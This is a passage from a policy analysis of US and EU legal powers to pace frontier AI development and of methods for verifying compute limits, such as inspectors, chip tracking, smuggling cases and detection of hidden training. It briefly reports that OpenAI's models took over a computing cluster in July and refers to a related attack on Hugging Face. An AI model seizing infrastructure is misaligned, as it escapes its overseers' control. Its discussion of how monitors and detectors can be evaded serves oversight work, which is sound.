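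A smaller version might be easier to defend. The government could place priority orders for inference, for example to find weaknesses in critical software, and companies would have to move chips from other work to fill them. The government would have to pay for these orders. At the price implied by Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, renting half of the fleet OpenAI is estimated to have had at the end of 2025 would cost about $7.7 billion a year. The government would also need a real use for the results, because a judge who saw the orders as a pretext for slowing research could strike them down.

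An order to leave chips idle would have an even weaker legal basis. Congress has since restricted the President's power under the Act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to cases where the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and there is no less disruptive way to meet defence needs. The Korean War limits freed metal for the military, but a pause would not meet a need for chips. Officials would have to argue that withholding compute promotes national defence because an unsafe AI system threatens it.

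They might find some support in how far presidents have already stretched the term "national defence". Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that administrations of both parties have used an ever-expanding definition of it to subsidise favoured industries. But companies that receive subsidies seldom sue, whereas a company told to stop training its next model would have strong reason to.

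The Act's provision for voluntary agreements has had less attention and may be more useful for pacing. Competitors who agree to limit their output risk breaking antitrust law, which is one reason Amodei wants government support for common limits. Companies that join an agreement under the Act and keep to its terms have a defence against antitrust claims. The President must first find a threat to national defence or defence preparedness, and the government supervises the agreement. Companies could use this provision to agree on a joint waiting period or a shared cap on research compute without a new statute, but the agreement would not bind a company that refused to join.

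### Emergency economic powers

Supporters of quick action also mention the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. After declaring an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad, the President can use it to block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The government has already used this power to set compute thresholds. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has prohibited Americans from making many kinds of investment in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. For systems above 10^23 operations, investors generally have to notify the Treasury.

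That rule has two tiers and a clear foreign target. A cap on American companies would address no obvious foreign threat and, in most cases, regulate no foreign property interest. The government could cite foreign shareholders, foreign customers or Chinese attempts to steal models, but each connection would cover only part of what the companies do.

The Supreme Court made such arguments harder to sustain in February 2026, when it held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog applied the ruling to AI in a comment. The reader said the Court had refused to exempt foreign affairs from the "major questions" doctrine, under which the government needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The Court had also counted it against the President that nobody had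 used IEEPA for tariffs before. The reader added that nobody had used such laws to pace a technology, although the 1951 order did temporarily halt colour television to save materials.

The comment somewhat overstates the ruling. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. A compute cap would face a similar difficulty under either approach, because IEEPA does not mention training runs and a cap on a trillion-dollar industry is plainly a major question.

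### Whether the government could require pacing now

The AI Futures Project wrote in August that the US government could already require companies to pace AI development "with essentially no further preparation". But it acknowledged in the same post that some of its proposals might need approval from Congress, and that creating an agency with the power to compel audits might need a separate act. It mentioned the Defense Production Act only as a possible way to control the supply of compute.

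The claim is plausible administratively, since an auditor could begin checking next week whether a company's chips were serving customers, but it is much weaker legally. The critical reader objected that no statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or caps on capabilities. That is correct for federal law, and the AI Futures Project's post doesn't identify a statute that would authorise its first three options. State laws do mention large training runs, but only to decide who has to report.

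The same reader estimated that even a successful attempt would take four to six years. An agency usually needs 12 to 24 months to publish a draft rule, answer comments and issue the final version, and a single district judge can then suspend it. A new statute would have to pass several committees and win 60 votes in the Senate before the agency could start. Since the AI Futures Project's members expect Automated Coder between 2027 and 2030, the rules could take effect after the event meant to trigger them.

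Congress can act faster than this timetable in a crisis. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress can also put the compute threshold and the duty to comply in the statute itself, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does with its pause at 10^25 operations, so that companies have to comply before any agency writes a rule. This approach suits a cap on the size of a single training run, but not the 70/25 split, because someone has to define safety research, customer work and the exceptions to publication.

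Some readers replied, with some justification, that legal authority matters less than the objection assumes, since the government was already directing AI companies without it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's unpublished framework for reviewing new models as a de facto licensing system, although the June executive order disclaims any authority for licensing. Companies that need federal contracts, chip export licences and grid connections have good reasons to cooperate.

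Pressure of this kind is a poor basis for a tier because companies can resist it. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February even when Hegseth threatened to invoke a Cold War statute. If a company sues, the courts can act quickly. When President Truman seized steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not given him the power. An emergency pause on AI research might similarly last a few weeks before a court struck it down. That could be long enough to contain a dangerous model, but not for a slowdown of a year or two.

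Some options would also raise constitutional problems even if Congress authorized them. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984, so a company forced to publish a quarter of its research could demand compensation. MIRI's proposed restrictions on AI research would go further, and researchers would surely bring a free-speech challenge to any ban on publishing their results. A cap on the use of chips would be easier to defend because it would restrict equipment rather than speech.

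Auditors also need a legal right of access. All four of the AI Futures Project's options depend on outsiders with deep access to the companies, and that access is currently voluntary. Another reader pointed out that a company can cooperate while the findings are harmless, then narrow the access once an audit might stop a training run. Bank examiners don't have this problem because a statute guarantees their access. A law that only guaranteed auditors' access wouldn't limit anyone's compute, but a government could hardly enforce the later tiers without it.

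Preparation needs less from Congress. Of IFP's 23 recommendations, only eight are addressed to Congress, alone or together with agencies. The Commerce Department's CAISI could already write the guidelines for a sudden acceleration, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could start tracking chip sales. But Congress would have to provide the larger budget that IFP thinks CAISI needs.

### Export controls and the Diffusion Rule

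Export control is the only area where the government has operated something like a tiered regime for compute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS require licences to export or re-export sensitive goods, or to transfer them within a foreign country. Congress exempted these rules from the usual notice-and-comment procedure and from most ordinary court review. BIS can therefore issue an "interim final" rule, put it into force within days and take comments afterwards.

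Export control law does not cover an American company that trains a model in Texas with American staff, but it treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export. An administration could exploit this rule to slow a company that employs many foreign researchers, as it restricted Anthropic's foreign users in June. The effect would depend on whom the company had hired rather than on how dangerous its work was.

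In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions by country. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, compared it to Allied rationing in the First World War. Companies in eighteen allied countries and territories could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Dozens of others, including India, Israel and Poland, faced a cap on each country's total.

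BIS set these caps in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An 8-bit operation therefore counts half as much as a 16-bit one, unlike in the European Commission's method. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, according to Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know*, so the cap of 790 million TPP for a middle-group country through 2027 equalled about 50,000 H100s. A country that used all of them for one training run at 40% utilisation could reach 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. The cap therefore mostly slowed the spread of large models rather than preventing it.

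Companies could move to a looser tier by meeting conditions. A data-centre operator from the middle group could install more than six times its whole country's allowance if it passed a security review. Large cloud companies from the US and its allies could obtain one authorisation for most of the world if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips at home or in allied countries and no more than 7% in any other country (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). Small buyers needed no licence for up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

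The rule also controlled the export of model weights, beginning at 10^26 operations, but this threshold could rise without a new decision by BIS. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), a private model was exempt if it was trained with less compute than the most powerful openly published model. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the control would have started above that figure. This kept the rule from restricting what anyone could already download. But a single publication could also have loosened the limit for everyone, however dangerous the published model was.

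Companies never had to comply with the rule. In May 2025, when most of the duties were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. If a tier is created by executive rule, a president can end it in practice by telling officials not to enforce it.

### From the March draft to the November rule

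The administration's first attempt at a replacement sorted buyers by the size of the installation. A draft from March 2026 had bands at 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips, with heavier conditions on larger projects. H100s in those numbers, running at 40% utilisation, would perform about 1.3 × 10^25, 1.3 × 10^27 and 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year. These bands resemble the tiers in the proposals for domestic limits more than the Diffusion Rule's country groups did, because they depend on how much compute someone controls. But a limit on the number of chips, unlike a limit in TPP, allows more compute each time Nvidia releases a faster chip. The administration withdrew the draft before it took effect.

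Meanwhile the US government relaxed other controls. In January, BIS (2026) replaced its presumption against licensing sales to China with a case-by-case review for chips, such as Nvidia's H200, that have a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. Applicants had to show that the sales would not reduce supplies for American customers and that a laboratory in the US had tested the product. In July the government allowed approved companies in the United Arab Emirates to receive AI chips without a licence. In *News and Updates* (2026), BIS justified the change by citing the country's military partnership with the US and its promise to invest in American data centres.

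On 16 November, however, BIS tightened its controls with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere. The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the exporter knows will give certain companies access to "more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'", as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes it. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, of which China is by far the most important.

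The threshold is low. In H100s it comes to

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips,

and at 40% utilisation those chips would deliver in one year

758 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

A customer at the rule's threshold that used its chips for a full year on one model would thus use almost exactly the amount of compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A Chinese company just below the threshold could still complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about five months, but it would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

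The rule is based on computing capacity, regardless of how the customer uses it, so it covers inference and experiments as well as training. The only general exception is for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products to shoppers, and the exporter must report the arrangement. BIS adds up the capacity of sites that share workloads "as a unified whole", so splitting the work among them does not avoid the rule. Chips already in place can also come under the rule, because BIS treats a data centre's change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as a transfer that needs authorisation.

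Data centres that already provide this much compute to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so their deadline is 17 February 2027. A second part of the rule requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that file monthly reports. It also restores a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for the companies approved in July, and finally deletes the Diffusion Rule.

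| Scheme | What decides the tier | Main levels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | The buyer's country, then its security | Free access; about 50,000 H100s per country; no access | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| Draft of March 2026 | Size of the installation | 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips | Withdrawn |
| Interim final rule, November 2026 | Compute supplied to Chinese and other restricted companies | About 760 H100s | In force since 19 November 2026 |

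The November rule gives the government ways to tighten controls. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS can also notify an individual company that a particular shipment now needs a licence. The stated ground for listing a country is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but the rule doesn't require anyone to measure that risk. The law firms' summaries describe no condition for removing a country from the list.

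Events unrelated to any formal trigger seem to have decided the timing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned days earlier amid a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told Hindustan Times that the affair had greatly increased the government's willingness to act. Over two years the controls tightened, lapsed, loosened and tightened again after an election, two bargains with foreign governments and a scandal, and no measurement of AI capabilities visibly played a part.

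### Doubts about the November rule

BIS may not have had the authority to issue all of the rule. It had earlier advised cloud companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS then supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to such services, but Congress hasn't passed it. Fedasiuk recalled that the Commerce Department's lawyers had concluded in the mid-2000s that the department lacked this authority.

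BIS has partly avoided the problem by tying the duty to the chips. It requires a licence to ship hardware to a data centre with a forbidden purpose, and export law has long taken purpose into account. This legal argument is weakest for chips that arrived lawfully years ago and have not moved. WilmerHale points out that the rule requires existing data centres to get a licence but doesn't identify what they are prohibited from doing without one.

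BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), written by lawyers for National Law Review, expresses surprise that the prohibition had apparently existed all along. A foreign data centre operator that relied on the earlier advice would have a good argument that it had no fair warning. The operator might still hesitate to sue, because BIS can refuse it licences for the next generation of chips and the exemption from ordinary court review limits the grounds for a challenge.

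If courts accept the rule, BIS will have shown that a government can regulate the use of compute by attaching conditions to chip sales. Congress could do the same domestically by requiring American buyers to accept a cap as a condition of purchase. BIS could not impose that requirement alone, because a sale within the United States is not an export.

### Bills that would add domestic powers

The FRONTIER Act would fill part of this gap. Besides requiring reports, it would let the government suspend the development of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed in August for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Congress had not enacted the bill by early December.

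A suspension power would be most useful against one company with one visibly dangerous project. It is poorly suited to the slower danger of automated research, because each month of faster progress may add a little risk without making catastrophe imminent, and a company could fairly say that its latest model was only slightly better than the last. The bill would let the government go from monitoring a project to stopping it, but would not provide partial limits in between.

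The AI Kill Switch Act, also still a bill, deals with shutting down AI systems. Such a power could have mattered in July, when OpenAI's models had taken over a computing cluster, but it would not limit how fast companies train new models. It would also help only if officials learned of the emergency in time, which the delay in tracing the attack on Hugging Face makes doubtful.

A bill would have to specify who can move the country between tiers, on what evidence and for how long. The Supreme Court lets Congress delegate such choices if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Congress could, for example, set a range for the cap, let an agency choose a figure within it when specified measurements change, and make each tightening expire after six months unless Congress renewed it. Courts would have less reason to object to such a statute than to a new interpretation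 of a law from 1950.

States might act first. The AI Futures Project thinks state enforcement could be enough for some of its proposals, and most of the leading American developers are based in California. Opponents would object that a state cap regulates a national industry, and Congress may block such caps. A bipartisan discussion draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

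### A lawsuit seeking a halt

On 12 November 2026 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, which Congress had not done. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the threat that AI could pose to humanity.

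Those laws are broad enough that a judge can order a company to stop an unfair practice even if no other statute forbids it. But a private plaintiff must normally show that it has already lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult when the main harm is in the future. The executives' warnings help to prove that the companies knew of the danger, but not that training a model is unfair to consumers. A judge may also well decide that the legislature should settle such a large question.

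Even if the plaintiffs won, the resulting tier would be awkward to run. The judge would have to define the most advanced models and supervise compliance, with no expert agency to revise the definition as algorithms improved. The order would bind only the five defendants, so their competitors could continue. The plaintiffs are more likely to gain access to internal documents before trial, if the case gets that far.

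### The European Commission's powers

The EU has gone further than the US in writing a graduated procedure into law, although it applies to individual models, not to compute. Developers' duties under the AI Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply.

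The Commission can start by demanding documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. A panel of scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert" about a specific danger. The Commission can then require the company to comply with its duties or, where an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, to reduce the risk. It can also require the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before ordering these measures, it may open a dialogue with the company and accept binding promises instead.

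A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, 500 times the highest penalty in New York's law. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, but they cannot argue, as they could in the US, that the legislature never mentioned the subject.

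These powers are limited because they apply only to the European market. The Commission can keep a model from European customers, but it cannot order an American company to stop training the next one or to stop using an unreleased model for research in the United States. It could not have withdrawn the unreleased model involved in the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was not selling it. A company that cared more about automating its own research than about European revenue could postpone its European launch and continue training and using its models internally.

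## Whether limits can be checked and enforced

The European Commission can police its own market because products on sale are easy to notice. A compute limit, however, applies to work inside a company's data centres, often months before outsiders hear of it. The enforcer needs some way to see that work, but the company has good commercial reasons to keep most of it secret.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Inspectors must check that the computing a company declares is what the company says it is. They must also establish that nobody is doing undeclared computing, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Each kind of limit needs a different mix of checks:

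| Limit | What inspectors must establish | Most practical check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | How many chips exist and who holds them | Producers' sales records, compared with counts on site | Smuggled chips |
| Size of a cluster | Which chips can work together | Site visits, electricity use | Several sites sharing one job |
| Total FLOP of a training run | Which chips worked on it, and for how long | Job records, with samples run again | Jobs missing from the records |
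| Shares for customers and research | The purpose of each job | Auditors inside the company | Mislabelled research |
| Inference only | That no chip is training a model | Power readings, or network links too slow for training | Disguised training |
| Ban on certain research | What people and AI systems are working on | Code review, interviews, whistleblowers | Small secret sites |

Some of these limits also need much more precise measurement than others. For example, a company with one million H100-equivalents might be allowed to use 5% of them for capabilities research. If auditors can account for its chip-hours only to within 5%, the company could double its research compute undetected, gaining another 6 × 10^26 FLOP a year. A complete pause is easier to police because any research job breaks the rule, so inspectors need to find only one.

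### Inspectors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, a practice with a precedent in the nuclear industry. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

An evaluator with an employee's access can read the records of each computing job, see which runs the company is planning and ask the people responsible what a job is for. A power meter, by contrast, gives much the same reading whether a chip is answering a customer or one of the company's own engineers. Evaluators are therefore most useful for rules about purpose, such as a minimum share of compute for customers or a waiting period before a new model may assist research.

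This kind of check can start as soon as a company opens its doors, as METR's 11-week study of Anthropic showed.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes giving similar access to a rival state. Under this plan, called Whole-Lab Inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside both countries' leading AI companies. They would walk through offices and data centres, question staff, and have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and data on what the chips were doing.

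Companies already keep most of these records. According to AI Frontiers, most companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and they log experiments to keep track of compute. Inspectors could use AI systems to search this material for signs of a violation, then investigate suspicious cases themselves.

To enforce a ban on autonomous AI research, inspectors would start with the jobs that used the most compute and check whether any were meant to make models more capable. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision, track a company's internal inference, and stop AI systems from launching training runs. To enforce limits on post-training, they would compare a model's abilities before and after the training and check which skills the data was meant to teach. A government could then allow training for specific uses, such as medicine,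 while forbidding broader improvements.

No other verification method exposes as many secrets as letting a rival country's inspectors read a company's entire code base. AI Frontiers argues that companies have few secrets left to lose, because researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers, breakthroughs circulate widely inside each company, and a determined state can bribe staff or break into networks. Many individual ideas probably do leak in these ways, but stealing them one at a time is slower than reading all the code with permission. The inspections could also weaken the agreement, because inspectors who took the best ideas home would help both countries get more out of the compute they were still allowed.

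The proposal is modelled on nuclear arms control, in which American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Those inspectors could do their job without learning how to build a warhead, but inspectors at an AI company would have to understand its methods well enough to recognise a forbidden one.

### Finding and counting chips

Inspectors at a known company cannot detect a project elsewhere. To help find such projects, AI Frontiers proposes requiring the leading chip producers to hand over detailed records of what they have made and sold. Inspectors would subtract the chips they could account for, then use satellite images and electricity data to look for the rest. Sales records show how many chips each customer has, but contain no information about the customer's models.

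Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, because only a few factories make the chips, while a state might disguise a data centre or spread a training run over several small ones. Inspectors could begin at once by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed.

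Electricity data and satellites work best for detecting very large sites. A cluster of 1,000 H100s draws only about 1.25 megawatts before cooling, no more than many ordinary factories. In 29 days at 40% utilisation, that cluster could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI agreement's ban begins. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection, but found no published study of how often the method would mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training.

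A chip can also help to prove where it is. In the method that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time taken puts an upper limit on the distance. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

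300,000 km/s × 0.01 s / 2 = 1,500 km

away. Mainland China is about 2,000 km from Kuala Lumpur at its nearest point, so a server there could confirm that a chip was not in mainland China. A slow answer would prove nothing, because ordinary networks add delays of their own.

Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. According to one estimate in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method reveals a chip's approximate location but not how its owner uses it. It also depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted that key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Demonstrations on cooperative owners' chips therefore don't show whether the method would work against a state.

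Congress may soon require something of this kind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* repeats a House committee's description of the bill as requiring location verification. However, ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reported that this version did not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off-switch, and accepted existing security practices as a way to comply.

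The Act would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, though inventory monitoring could amount to little more than better record-keeping. On 3 December, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it has not yet passed this one.

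Nvidia and other companies had argued that chip tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. But in the same week, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the US would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chips' locations for US government audits.

### Evidence from chip smuggling

American export controls are the best available test of how well a government can keep track of chips. The largest known case involves servers from a manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of the manufacturer's co-founders, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to divert servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

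According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, which went on to China in unmarked boxes. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that at least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100-equivalent, $510 million would buy about 16,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than 20 times the November export rule's licensing threshold, and enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six months. The full $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000, which could complete the same run in 36 days. These figures are rough because newer chips give more computing power per dollar and part of the price pays for the rest of the server.

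The scheme also survived a physical inspection. By the time a Commerce Department officer came to check on servers that were supposedly in storage, the real servers had gone to China and the warehouse contained thousands of non-working dummies with false labels. The officer could have discovered this by switching on a few at random, because a dummy can't run a program or prove its identity. Inspectors under an AI agreement would need the right to run such tests as well as to count servers.

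The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder has not pleaded guilty, and the manager remains a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it says an independent review found that its current senior managers had not known of the alleged scheme. In August, Taiwan indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia, over illegal server exports, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). Singapore is also investigating and has complained of limited cooperation from Supermicro, but the company disputes this (Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*).

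The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in 2024. In June 2025 its agents inspected the company, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list. But a Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months (Tom's Hardware, *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*). Nvidia says it had the department's permission. An earlier investigation alleged that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of chips into China. Megaspeed says it obeys all laws, and the joint government statement on the case announced no charges (Business Today, *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*). Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings (MeriTalk, *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe;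 AI Chip Controls Tighten*).

Other estimates of the trade are also in the billions. Transformer reported in 2025 that the Financial Times had found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China within three months. A Senate sponsor's office counts at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. These figures probably overlap, and many rest on allegations, so they can't simply be added.

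How much a leak of chips matters depends on the kind of limit. Eighty thousand H100-equivalents were about half a percent of the world's AI computing power in January 2026, so a leak of that size would not erase the American lead. The same leak would be disastrous under an agreement that forbids unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents.

Punishment has also been slow. The Supermicro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, and a court will not sentence Sun until September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. The main charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The government has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations, and the Commerce Department says fines in export cases are 18 times as high as under the Biden administration. At the pace of the Supermicro case, though, a buyer could use smuggled chips for almost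 four years before anyone goes to prison.

One remedy is to pay whistleblowers. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May, would give them 10% to 30% of the resulting fines and require an investigation of any credible report within 60 days, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

### Telling training from inference

Even a perfect chip count would not show whether a company was following a rule that allows inference but forbids training. Software can often distinguish training from inference by a chip's power use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a classifier that identified training with 97% accuracy, even for model families absent from its training data. Power readings expose very little because the inspector never sees the company's code or data.

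Even 97% accuracy can leave inspectors with a lot of extra work. If 3% of honest jobs set off an alarm, a company that runs 10,000 such jobs a day would trigger 300 false alarms. Inspectors would need a quick way to resolve them, such as access to the job records.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested a classifier for hidden training against operators who tried to deceive it. The classifier used only readings that the chips already provide. But it learns from examples, so it may miss kinds of evasion that the examples didn't include.

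*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tries to avoid this problem. The researchers recorded the electric current while chips did their declared work, and built a check that raises an alarm whenever the current stops matching the recording. The check needs no examples of cheating, but the recording must be honest, because a company that trained a model while the inspectors were recording could make training look normal.

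Alternatively, engineers could make a data centre unfit for training. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text for customers would fit through the slow connections, but the updates that chips exchange during a large training run would not.

A rough calculation shows how wide the gap is. Suppose a group sends out 10,000 tokens a second, and each takes up about 200 bytes once it is packaged for transmission, a figure from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The connection must then carry 2 million bytes a second. One full update of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take

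10^12 / (2 × 10^6) = 500,000 seconds,

or almost six days. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates several times a minute. Methods for distributed training are narrowing this gap, though. If a method needed only a hundredth as much communication, the update would take 83 minutes, and at least one group has trained a much smaller model with exchanges only every 38 minutes.

A group of 128 H100s running at 40% utilisation could also train a model by itself. It would reach 10^24 FLOP in seven and a half months but would need 62 years to reach 10^26. Slow connections between groups would therefore enforce a high cap much better than the low one in the MIRI agreement.

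Converting a data centre so that it can only do inference requires small changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody reverses those changes, but they wouldn't need to see any code. The conversion would not stop automated research, because AI systems doing inference can still propose ideas and write programs. To detect that, someone would have to examine what the systems were writing.

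### Network taps and secure hardware

Rival governments want to check each other's computing without handing over their secrets. Cankaya and colleagues propose placing a device on every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world. The device computes a hash of all the data that passes through it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the company keeps the data.

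Later the inspector picks some fingerprints at random. The company must take the matching data to a secure facility that both sides trust, where computers repeat the declared work and confirm that it gives the same results. The inspector learns whether the records are true without reading them. If a company has falsified 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks will catch it with a probability of

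1 − 0.999^3200 ≈ 96%,

however much traffic there is in total.

With this design, neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. Simple optical parts split the light in the cable, so the company can see exactly what the inspector receives. The researchers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They leave other problems to future work, such as repeating AI computations exactly and making sure a building has no hidden connections.

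A tap at the data centre's boundary is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from getting out, but it does not stop the work itself. It suits a ban on large models, which fill a thousand gigabytes or more, better than a ban on research, because a useful finding may fit in a single sentence.

Secure chips could give more direct evidence through attestation, in which a chip uses a built-in key to sign a statement about which program it is running. The H100 can do this, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that attestation does not yet work for jobs spread over many chips, as all large training runs are. In a related method, proof of training, the company saves copies of the model at intervals during the run. An inspector then repeats a few randomly chosen stretches of the training to check that each copy leads to the next. This could confirm how much compute a declared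 run used, but nobody has yet shown that the method is secure against a determined cheat.

Chips could also count their own operations. The H100 already contains counters, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and an owner may be able to tamper with them. Proposed designs would put the counter in a sealed case that erases its keys if someone opens it, or scatter thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

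*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 such mechanisms, some of them in more than one version. The ratings are one author's judgement of the published literature:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ready now | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, recognising training by cooperative customers, site inspections |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks by signal delay, limits on networks outside the chip |
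| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, attestation for large training runs, proof of training, off-switches |
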